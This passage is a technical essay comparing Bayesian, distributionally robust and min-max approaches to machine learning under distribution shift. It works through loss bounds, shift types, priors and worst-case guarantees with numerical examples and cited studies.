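# Bayesian, distributionally robust and min-max learning under distribution shift: a comparison

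## The gap between training data and the population, and three ways to deal with it

Machine learning fits a model to examples and then applies it to new cases. In supervised learning, the most common form, each training example pairs an input, such as a patient's test results, with an outcome, such as whether the patient developed sepsis. The fitted model predicts the outcome from the input. Its accuracy on new cases depends partly on how well the training examples represent those cases, which they never do perfectly. There may be too few examples, or they may come from a different hospital, country or year than the new cases.

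Three families of methods deal with this mismatch. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the populations that might be the true one and choose the model that does best on average over them. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss on the worst population among those close to the training data. Min-max methods over a fixed set also minimise the worst-case loss, but over a set of populations specified beforehand, such as five particular hospitals. The three share a good deal of mathematics but can produce different models from the same data.

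### Learning as minimising an unknown loss

Write $Z=(X,Y)$ for an input together with its outcome, and $\theta$ for a model. The loss $\ell(\theta,Z)$ measures how bad the model's prediction is on one case, for instance 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. For any distribution $Q$ of cases, the expected loss is

$$R(\theta,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

If $Q$ is the target distribution, meaning the distribution of the cases on which people will use the model, then the aim of learning is to make $R(\theta,Q)$ as small as possible. Nobody can do this directly, because nobody knows $Q$. What one has is $n$ examples from a training distribution $P$. The standard remedy, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), replaces the expectation with the average over those examples:

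$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta,\hat P_n)=\arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,Z_i).$$

Here $\hat P_n$ is the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each training example. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the theory behind ERM to the stochastic programs that Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955.

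ERM selects the model with the lowest training loss, so that loss tends to underestimate the model's expected loss in the population. Wang and Wang (2022) show in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* that the average training loss need not be an upper bound on the expected population loss, so reducing the training loss does not guarantee control of the population loss.

### Sampling error and distribution shift

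The empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ differs from the target distribution $Q$ in two ways. Sampling error is the gap between $\hat P_n$ and the training distribution $P$, and distribution shift is the gap between $P$ and $Q$. More examples from $P$ reduce the sampling error but not the distribution shift.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, give a bound that shows the two side by side. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and $M$, that the possible cases fill a bounded region, and that moving a case by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$. Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the ERM model satisfies

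$$R(\hat\theta,Q)-J_Q\;\le\; L\,d_W(P,Q)+(J_P-J_Q)+\frac{24\,C}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the loss on the target minus $J_Q$, the lowest loss that any available model could achieve there, and $J_P$ is the corresponding lowest loss on the training distribution. The number $C$ measures how rich the class of models is, and $d_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The last two terms shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, while the other two do not contain $n$.

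Li and colleagues also give an example in which the shift increases the actual loss, not just the upper bound on it. Every training case is $z=1$, the loss is $|1-\theta z|$, and $\theta$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. ERM selects $\theta=1$, which has zero training loss. If every target case is, for example, $z=1.5$, that model has a loss of 0.5, equal to the full distance of the shift, although $\theta=2/3$ would have had zero loss. More training data would not reduce this loss, because every new case would also be $z=1$.

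The same split appears in confidence intervals. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, consider $n$ observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and ask for an interval that covers the mean of any target distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another) of $\delta$. The interval is

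$$\bar X\pm\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{2\delta}\right),$$

where $\bar X$ is the sample mean and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is about 1.96 for 95% coverage. Take $\delta=0.005$. With 100 observations the half-width is about 0.30, with 10,000 it is 0.12, and it never falls below 0.10.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show how large the error from an unrepresentative sample can be, even when the goal is to learn a single number. ERM with squared loss estimates the vaccination rate by the sample average. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared an online survey of about 25,000 people a week in India with official records. The online survey overestimated the rate by 37 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a designed telephone survey of about 2,700 people. In a typical week, a simple random sample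 of two people would have been as accurate as the online survey. A correlation of only about 0.004 between having had the vaccine and answering the survey was enough to cause this error. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) had already documented the effect in American surveys, one of them with about 250,000 responses a week. The extra responses made the confidence intervals narrower around the wrong value.

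The literature often conflates the two gaps and uses the term "distributional uncertainty" for both. Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, use it for the mismatch between $\hat P_n$ and $P$ that comes from scarce data, while Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann use it for a mismatch between $P$ and $Q$, as does *Calibrated inference* (2022). A guarantee against one mismatch does not cover the other. Li and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees for DRO require the set of distributions to shrink to nothing as $n$ grows. This makes DRO a tool against overfitting and leaves a shift of fixed size uncovered.

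Errors or an adversary may also corrupt the examples before training, but the three approaches in their basic forms assume clean training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) both separate this contamination from sampling error and shift, which cause harm after training. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann explain that contamination calls for the opposite remedy. Classical robust statistics gives suspicious data points less weight than $1/n$, whereas distributional robustness gives some points more, because cases like them may be common in the target.

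### Kinds of shift

A shift can change the inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them, and the difference matters because the remedies differ.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of the inputs $X$ changes, but the outcome depends on them as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives changing patient demographics as an example. A clinic's patients may become older on average, while a patient of a given age and condition faces the same risk as before.

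**Label shift** is a change in how common each outcome is, while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. The standard example is flu, which is more common in winter but has the same symptoms all year. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses diseases and symptoms to explain that the assumption suits problems in which the outcome causes the input. Label shift usually changes the right prediction for a given input. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without it do. The probability that a patient with a fever has flu is then 0.30 if 5% of patients have flu, and 0.67 if 20% do.

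**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the proportions of the same groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of data sets with realistic shifts. It represents the training distribution as a mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$ of group distributions $P_g$ and lets only the weights $q_g$ change. In one example, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on where the images come from. *WILDS* treats entirely new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data, as a separate problem.

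**Y|X shift**, which many authors call concept shift or concept drift, is a change in how the outcome depends on the input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays. Doctors might have labelled it bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and the same pattern COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that Y|X shift was the most common kind in the tabular data it assembled.

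Real shifts mix these kinds. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts employment from census data. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland only has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, improving accuracy in Maryland may require new data from there or new input variables. One can tell these cases apart only for inputs that occur in both states. If a kind of person never appears in the West Virginia data, one can't compare their chances of employment in the two states.

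The combined effect can be large in hospitals. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared three intensive-care data sets, two American and one Swiss. Between any two of them, 37% to 60% of the 48 clinical measurements showed statistically significant differences. With so many patients, even small differences are significant, so their size is more informative. Between the Swiss data and each American set, 16 to 18 measurements differed by a medium or large amount, compared with seven between the two American sets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a neural network trained on American patients scored 0.676 on Swiss patients, while the same design trained on the full Swiss data scored 0.748. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that a commercial sepsis model in use at hundreds of American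 hospitals scored 0.63 on the same scale in an outside test and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

### Two models and two groups

An invented example illustrates the choice between the approaches. A population has two groups, and group 2 makes up 10% of the training data. Two models are available, and their losses on each group are known.

| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Average, group 2 at 10% | Average, group 2 at 50% |
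|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.225 |

ERM selects model A by a wide margin. But if group 2 makes up a share $q$ of the target, A's loss is $0.10+0.30q$ and B's is $0.20+0.05q$, so B is better when $q>0.4$.

Sampling error is unlikely to matter much here. With 1,000 random training examples, the observed share of group 2 will usually fall within two percentage points of its share in the training distribution. But we can't tell from those examples whether the group's share in the target distribution is 10% or 50%, because that depends on the shift.

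### The three objectives

Each approach replaces the single distribution $\hat P_n$ in ERM with many candidate distributions $Q$. The approaches differ in how they choose the candidates and combine the losses under them.

| Approach | Objective | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | $\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Q\sim\pi}\,R(\theta,Q)$ | Lowest loss on average, with probability weights $\pi$ on the candidates |
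| DRO | $\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,d(Q,\hat P_n)\le r} R(\theta,Q)$ | Lowest loss on the worst distribution within distance $r$ of the sample |
| Min-max over a fixed set | $\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U} R(\theta,Q)$ | Lowest loss on the worst member of a set $\mathcal U$ named in advance |

The Bayesian weights $\pi$ start as a prior, which expresses beliefs held before seeing the data, and the data update them to a posterior. In DRO the set of candidates is called the ambiguity set, and its radius $r$ limits how far the candidates can be from the sample. The set $\mathcal U$ may contain groups, constraints on the population, or permitted changes to the inputs. Some versions replace the loss in the last row with regret, which is the loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on the same distribution. Regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated models to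 the training loss, is closely related to all three.

In the running example, a Bayesian whose weights reflect only sampling error will put most weight on group 2 shares near 10% and choose A, while one who gives enough weight to targets dominated by group 2 will choose B. DRO gives A if the radius is small and can give B if the ball includes shares well above 40%. If the fixed set contains each group on its own, min-max learning gives B whatever the training proportions were, because the worst cases are 0.40 for A and 0.25 for B.

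DRO is itself a min-max problem, as its formula shows, and some papers use the two names interchangeably. Wang and Wang write of "min-max distributionally robust optimization". Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, start from a given family of reweightings of the training distribution and remark that researchers typically study this setting under the name of DRO. Kuhn and colleagues let the ambiguity set be any family of distributions that fits the available information, such as the set in Scarf's 1958 inventory problem, which contains all demand distributions with a given mean and variance. This comparison distinguishes the two by how the set is chosen. Below, "DRO" means that the set is a ball around the training data, unless otherwise stated, and "min-max over a fixed set" means that the possibilities are specified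 in advance, without reference to their distance from the sample.

### Four measures of reliability

Whether a method is reliable depends on what one measures, and the approaches do not aim at the same thing.

The most direct measure is the **average loss on the target**, $R(\theta,Q)$, or its excess over the best achievable loss. Li and colleagues use the excess and point out that DRO theory has mostly used either the excess loss without any shift or the worst case over the ball. A method can do well on those measures and still do badly on the actual target population.

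Dolin and colleagues also warn that average performance in a hospital may stay steady while a model gets worse for a particular group of patients. The **worst-case loss**, over groups or over a wider set of distributions, reveals this kind of failure. Koh and colleagues score models by performance on their worst group when the groups are the same in training and use, and typically by average performance when the target consists of new groups.

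**Calibrated uncertainty** means that stated confidence matches results. When a calibrated model assigns events a probability of 80%, they happen about 80% of the time, and its 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals that account only for sampling error are no longer calibrated under shift, as happened with those in the vaccination surveys. A calibrated model can be useful even if its loss is high, because a doctor can act on a prediction correctly marked as uncertain.

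Finally, one may want a **valid upper bound on the loss**, a number that the loss on the target will not exceed. Wang and Wang justify DRO this way. If the set of candidates contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on the true loss, so minimising it also limits the true loss. A valid bound can still be too loose to be useful. For example, 1 is always a valid bound on a loss between 0 and 1. In the running example, the bound for any mixture of the two groups is 0.40 for model A and 0.25 for model B. The loss of 0.130 that led ERM to choose model A is no longer a bound once group 2 makes up more than 10% of the target.

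## The Bayesian case: average over what the data leave open

In the running example, model A reaches its worst loss of 0.40 only if every target case comes from group 2. A Bayesian would ask how probable such a target is before giving up accuracy on group 1 to guard against it.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, which assigns a weight to each possibility. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed data under that possibility, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior.

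### Priors on parameters and priors on data distributions

In the classical version, the modeller assumes that outcomes follow a formula $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ with unknown parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and puts a prior $p(\theta)$ on the parameters. Write $D$ for the $n$ training examples. The posterior is

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

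To predict the outcome $y^*$ for a new input $x^*$, a Bayesian does not pick the best value of $\theta$ but averages the predictions of all values. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give this posterior predictive distribution for neural networks:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose only two parameter values are possible. One has posterior probability 0.75 and implies that a patient has a 20% risk of sepsis. The other has posterior probability 0.25 and implies a 60% risk. The predictive risk is then $0.75\times0.20+0.25\times0.60=0.30$. Using only the more probable value would give 0.20.

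The other version puts the prior on the data distribution itself. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, stress the practical difference. In their version $\theta$ is something to optimise, as in ERM, and the probabilities apply to the process that generates the data. The model therefore need not describe how the data arise, and it can be a deep network with any loss function. The objective is the one from the table above,

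$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Q\sim\pi}\,R(\theta,Q),$$

where $\pi$ is the posterior over distributions once there are data. Wang and Wang treat a prior on the parameters of a data distribution as a special case of this, because each parameter value picks out one distribution. Such a prior simply rules out all distributions that don't fit the formula.

### Averaging over distributions means using their mean

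Averaging over infinitely many distributions sounds difficult, but a short lemma turns it into a familiar problem. Let $\bar Q$ be the mean distribution, which gives each event the average of the probabilities that the candidates give it. Wang and Wang prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim\pi}\,R(\theta,Q)=R(\theta,\bar Q)$$

for every model $\theta$, provided that the average absolute loss is finite. The reason is that drawing a distribution from $\pi$ and then a case from that distribution is the same as drawing a case from the mixture. The posterior predictive distribution is a mixture of this kind.

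Suppose group 2's share of the target is either 10% or 50%, with probability one half each. Model A's average loss is $(0.130+0.250)/2=0.190$, and model B's is $(0.205+0.225)/2=0.215$. Assuming a share of 30% gives the same two numbers.

So a Bayesian can solve an ordinary learning problem on $\bar Q$, without searching for a worst case. The drawback is that the spread of the candidates doesn't affect the choice. Someone certain that the share is 30% and someone who thinks 10% and 50% equally likely will both choose A.

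Bariletto and Ho see this as a defect. Averaging treats a partly subjective belief as if it were a known frequency, and many people dislike acting on probabilities they can't back with evidence. They might prefer B, whose loss is 0.205 or 0.225, to A, whose loss is 0.130 or 0.250. Traditional Bayesians answer that a one-half chance of a loss should count the same whether it comes from a coin toss or from incomplete knowledge. The lemma can't settle this dispute, since it only shows what follows from averaging.

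### The Dirichlet process

The usual prior over all data distributions is the Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. Its two parameters are a prior guess $G$ at the data distribution and a number $\alpha$ that expresses how much one trusts the guess. For any event $E$, the unknown probability $Q(E)$ has mean $G(E)$ and variance $G(E)(1-G(E))/(1+\alpha)$, so a larger $\alpha$ keeps $Q$ closer to $G$.

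After $n$ examples the posterior is again a Dirichlet process, with strength $\alpha+n$ and mean

$$\bar Q=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,G+\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\,\hat P_n.$$

The prior guess therefore counts as much as $\alpha$ extra examples. With $\alpha=10$ and $n=90$, the guess has weight 0.1 and the data have weight 0.9. If the prior guess for the rate of a disease is 30% and the sample rate is 20%, the posterior mean is 21%. The posterior standard deviation is about 4 percentage points, down from 14 before the data.

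By the lemma, the Bayesian objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \left\{\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\,R(\theta,\hat P_n)+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,R(\theta,G)\right\}.$$

If $\alpha=0$, this is ERM. Otherwise the second term pulls the model towards one that would do well under the prior guess. Wang and Wang work out the effect on the estimated loss of a given model. Because $G$ is fixed in advance, only the first term varies from sample to sample, so the variance is multiplied by $(n/(\alpha+n))^2$, which is 0.81 in the example. But the estimate now has a bias of $\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,|R(\theta,G)-R(\theta,P)|$, where $P$ is the training distribution. The trade is worthwhile if the guess is close to $P$, and the bias disappears as $n$ grows.

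Finding a good guess is the hard part. Wang and colleagues note that people often have no knowledge on which to base $G$, and that using a uniform distribution instead may not be convincing.

### Coherence

One argument for representing ignorance by probabilities comes from betting. Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.6 that a patient has sepsis and also 0.6 that the patient does not. If they regard \$0.60 as a fair price for a bet that pays \$1, they will pay \$1.20 for the two bets and get back exactly \$1. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book.

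If a person's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that person a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this argument to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. De Finetti called beliefs with this protection coherent. Similar arguments support updating beliefs by conditioning on the data.

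The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reviews the objections. A person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek pointed out that the same incoherent prices would let a friendly bookmaker guarantee the person a gain. Defenders can reply that the bets only illustrate the inconsistency of valuing the same thing at two prices. Even if that reply succeeds, coherence is a weak requirement for machine learning, because someone who is sure that the target matches the training data can be coherent and badly wrong.

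### Undominated rules

Another argument, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is about the results of decision rules, which are procedures that turn data into decisions. A learning algorithm is a decision rule because it turns a training sample into a model. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is at least as low in every possible state of the world and lower in some state. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. There is little reason to use a dominated rule, whatever one thinks of priors.

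The running example shows how this leads to priors. Suppose that the target is either all group 1 or all group 2, and add a model C with losses of 0.16 and 0.34 on the two groups. Neither A nor B dominates C, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected losses of 0.15 and 0.325, both lower than C's. The admissible options are A, B and random choices between them. Each has the lowest average loss for some prior. A does if the probability of a group 2 target is at most 0.4, B does if it is at least 0.4, and the random choices do if it is exactly 0.4. C is not best for any prior.

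The same holds for any finite set of states. With finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and every Bayes rule for a prior that gives each state positive probability is admissible. Duanmu and Roy (2016) summarise these results in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*.

Further conditions are needed when there are infinitely many states. One of Wald's theorems assumes that the unknown parameters lie in a closed and bounded region, that probabilities and losses change continuously with them, that the set of possible actions is compact (roughly, that finitely many actions approximate all of them), and that each prior has a unique best rule. Every Bayes rule is then admissible, and for any other rule there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every state. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*,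 acknowledged that even simple problems can violate such conditions. For example, if the data are normal with variance 1 and the mean can be any number, the set of possible distributions is not compact. He dropped compactness for discrete data and replaced it with a weaker condition for continuous data.

Without such conditions, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayes rules. Take a single observation $x$ from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. If the prior on the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance $K$, the Bayes estimate under squared error is $\frac{K}{K+1}x$. This is $0.9x$ for $K=9$ and $0.99x$ for $K=99$. The estimate $x$ itself is admissible, but it is only the limit of these estimates as $K$ goes to infinity. Some limits of Bayes rules are inadmissible. Charles Stein showed that the corresponding limit is dominated when one estimates three or more means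 at once.

The theorems are a good reason to consider Bayes rules, but not a reason to prefer averaging to worst-case thinking. In the running example, the min-max choice over the two groups is B, which is also the Bayes choice for any prior that puts more than 0.4 on group 2. A prior is called least favourable if it makes the lowest achievable average loss as high as possible. Here that prior puts all its weight on group 2, and the lowest achievable average loss is 0.25. The theorems also don't help anyone choose a prior. Duanmu and Roy point out that the classical conditions exclude infinite-dimensional problems, such as learning an entire data distribution with a Dirichlet process. They recover a general link between admissible and Bayes rules by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities. This result is elegant but of little help in training a model.

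### Why uncertainty should grow away from the data

A Bayesian model can signal when its predictions are unreliable, which may be the approach's most attractive feature for machine learning. Many parameter values usually fit the training data about equally well. Because they all fit the data, they give similar predictions for inputs like those in the data, but their predictions can differ for other inputs. The posterior predictive distribution includes these differences, so it should be wider for unfamiliar inputs.

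A straight-line regression shows the effect exactly. Suppose there are 100 training points, the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a known standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. The posterior standard deviation of the line's height at a distance $d$ from the average input is $\sqrt{(1+d^2)/100}$. It is 0.10 at the average input, 0.51 at a distance of 5 and about 1.0 at a distance of 10.

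Slavutsky and Blei describe a logistic regression with two inputs, one that varies a lot and one that hardly varies, so the data carry almost no information about the second input's coefficient. Suppose, for instance, that the second input is 0 for a hospital's old scanner and 1 for a new one, and that all training patients had the old one. If the scanner coefficient's prior is independent of the other coefficients and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the coefficient keeps that distribution however many patients there are. For a patient whose risk would be 50% on the old scanner, coefficients within one standard deviation of the mean give a risk anywhere from 27% to 73% on the new one.

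In this example the width of the range can only come from the prior. If the modeller had left the scanner out of the model, the predictions for new-scanner patients would have been as confident as those for everyone else. A Bayesian model's predictions become less certain for an unfamiliar input only if the model includes parameter values that lead to different predictions for that input and gives those values enough weight.

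Slavutsky and Blei also emphasise that a new input doesn't change the posterior over $\theta$ in the classical model. The model treats inputs as fixed, so learning that a target patient had the new scanner provides no evidence about the coefficients. They propose a prior that adapts to new inputs, partly because Bayesian neural networks don't always become less certain under shift.

### What updating does about shift

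The Bayesian case depends on two assumptions. One is that the truth lies in the support of the prior, which roughly means that the prior gives some weight to distributions close to the truth. Updating only rescales the weights, so no amount of data can give weight to a possibility that started with none. The Dirichlet process is safer here than a parametric formula, because its support includes every distribution whose cases are possible under the guess $G$.

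The other assumption is that a model links the training data to the target. Bariletto and Ho make the usual choice and treat the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. This amounts to assuming that all cases come independently from one unknown distribution. The posterior describes this training distribution $P$, which is the right one if the target cases also come from it. If they don't, the posterior still concentrates around $P$ as the data accumulate, rather than around the target distribution.

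The running example makes this concrete. Take 1,000 training cases, 100 of them from group 2, and a Dirichlet process whose prior guess puts group 2 at 50%. The posterior mean of the share is

$$\frac{0.5\,\alpha+100}{\alpha+1000}.$$

With $\alpha=10$ this mean is 10.4%, and model A wins easily. For B to win, the mean must exceed 40%, which requires $\alpha>3000$, or $\alpha>30{,}000$ with 10,000 training cases in the same proportions. So a fixed prior that favours a balanced population loses its influence as the training set grows, even if the target is balanced. That is the correct response to sampling error, because the extra cases show that group 2 makes up about 10% of $P$, but they are not evidence about the target.

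Some Bayesian models handle covariate shift without an explicit shift term. A regression that models only $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ does not model how common different inputs are. If its formula is correct and the same $\theta$ applies to the target, covariate shift does not invalidate the posterior, although predictions for inputs that are rare in the training data may be very uncertain. But using the same $\theta$ for both populations assumes that there is no Y|X shift.

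To cover other shifts, one has to add them to the model. Suppose that observations have variance 1, that the prior on the training mean is flat, and that the target mean equals the training mean plus an unknown shift. If the prior on the shift is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, then the posterior standard deviation of the target mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n+\tau^2}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, this is 0.141 for 100 observations and 0.1005 for 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1. The confidence intervals of Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann have a similar minimum width. A Bayesian who leaves out the shift would report 0.01 for 10,000 observations. Data from one population carry no information about $\tau$, but data from several hospitals would, because the differences between hospitals can be used to estimate how far the next one may be from the rest.

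### Priors on shift

In the running example, the relevant unknown is the share $q$ of group 2 in the target. Suppose nothing is known about $q$ and the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. The losses are linear in $q$, so the expected losses depend only on its mean, 0.5. Model A has an expected loss of 0.250 and model B has 0.225, so a Bayesian chooses B, even though group 2 makes up only 10% of the training data.

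Now suppose that 20 cases arrive from the target and that 4 of them belong to group 2. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean after $k$ group 2 cases out of $m$ is $(k+1)/(m+2)$, here $5/22\approx0.227$. The expected losses become

$$\text{A: } 0.10+0.30\times0.227=0.168,\qquad \text{B: } 0.20+0.05\times0.227=0.211.$$

A is now the better choice. The probability that $q$ exceeds 0.4, in which case B would be better, has fallen from 60% to about 4%. Observing the group membership of twenty target cases, without their outcomes, was enough to reverse the decision. The Bayesian approach works well here because the decision is cautious at first and becomes less so when evidence makes caution unnecessary. How much the answer depends on the uniform prior is a separate question.

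The same idea extends to real shifts, which can rarely be described by one number. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) built a prior on how tabular data change over time. They generated about 30.7 million synthetic data sets from random causal models, in which each variable depends on some of the others. In each data set, a few of the dependencies change over time, and another random causal model determines how. Because the inputs and the outcome can be anywhere in the causal model, the prior covers covariate shift, label shift, Y|X shift and mixtures of them.

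A neural network then learned to predict the held-out later cases in these data sets. Given a new data set with time labels, it predicts future cases in a single pass, without further training. A network trained this way learns to approximate the Bayesian average, which is the posterior predictive distribution under the prior that generated the synthetic data.

Helli and colleagues tested the network on 8 artificial and 10 real data sets, training on earlier periods and predicting later ones. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The ranking score is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

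| Later periods | Strongest competitor | Network with a prior on shift |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 |
| Artificial data, ranking score | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Artificial data, calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Real data, accuracy | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Real data, ranking score | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Real data, calibration error | 0.083 | 0.062 |

One competitor, TabPFN, is an otherwise similar network whose prior contains no shift. The middle column shows its calibration errors, so the improvement over them is good evidence that the prior on shift helps. In a separate test, most of the gains also came from the prior and little came from the way the network encodes time. In one artificial problem, the networks had data from periods 0 to 3 and had to predict periods 4 to 6. The network with the shift prior moved the boundary between the classes in the right direction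 and became less confident over time, while TabPFN mostly kept its old boundary.

The gains on real data are much smaller, and the difference in ranking score is within the margin of error. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to milder shifts in the real data and partly to real changes being more complicated and harder to extrapolate. They concede that a prior with a few changing dependencies may not describe every real data set. On real data from the training periods, where nothing had shifted, the method was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network (0.814 against 0.822). It was also limited to small data sets, though *DCD-PFN* (2026) lists newer networks of the same type that can take in more data or use more varied priors.

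### In what sense averaging is robust

Averaging seems to offer no protection against a bad case, but Wang and Wang show that it offers some. Their argument uses Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has average $m$, then the probability that it exceeds $L$ is at most $m/L$. Applied to the loss of a model under a random distribution $Q$ from $\pi$, this gives

$$\pi\{R(\theta,Q)\le L\}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim\pi}R(\theta,Q)}{L}.$$

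The numerator is the Bayesian objective, so a Bayesian who minimises it gets the strongest guarantee of this form for any given $L$. Wang and Wang's main version bounds the gap between $R(\theta,Q)$ and the lowest loss achievable on the true distribution, and adds this lowest loss to the numerator. They call the resulting solution "probably approximately distributionally robust".

The guarantee is very loose. To reach a probability of 90%, $L$ must be ten times the average loss. Under the uniform prior on $q$, model B has an average loss of 0.225, so the inequality guarantees with 90% probability only that its loss is at most 2.25, even though B's loss can't exceed 0.25 for any mixture of the two groups. For model A, the inequality gives a 90% limit of 2.5, while a direct calculation from the prior gives $0.10+0.30\times0.9=0.37$. Limits computed directly from the posterior are usually tighter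 than those from the inequality. The inequality also holds for every model, including bad ones, so a Bayesian solution is robust in this sense because its average loss is low.

A more serious limitation is that the probability in the guarantee is subjective. It is the share of $\pi$'s weight on distributions where the loss is low, and it matches how often the model will succeed only if $\pi$ is a good description of the targets that occur. Suppose a Bayesian uses the 1,000 training cases and doesn't model the shift. Nearly all of the posterior weight is then on group 2 shares close to 10%, and the posterior probability that model A's loss is below 0.15 is almost 1. But if half of the target cases come from group 2, model A's loss is 0.25.

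## The distributionally robust case: prepare for the worst distribution near the data

A Bayesian who wants protection against a target dominated by group 2 must decide how probable such a target is. With DRO, the modeller only has to decide how far the target could be from the training data.

A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows why people might want to prepare for the worst distribution. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, because red and blue would both have to be less likely than one half. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler described a person who holds a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. Kuhn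 and colleagues trace the decision theory behind DRO to this work.

### The guarantee

Let $\mathcal B_r$ be the ball of distributions within distance $r$ of the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, and write

$$W_r(\theta)=\max_{Q'\in\mathcal B_r}R(\theta,Q')$$

for the worst-case loss of model $\theta$. If the target distribution $Q$ is in the ball, then $R(\theta,Q)\le W_r(\theta)$ for every model, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. DRO selects the model $\hat\theta_r$ with the smallest worst-case loss. The inequality applies to that model too, so

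$$R(\hat\theta_r,Q)\;\le\; W_r(\hat\theta_r)=\min_\theta W_r(\theta).$$

The right side depends only on the training data and the radius. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) calls it a certificate, and calls the probability that it is an upper bound its reliability. If the ball contains $Q$ for 95% of the training samples one might draw, the certificate's reliability is at least 95%.

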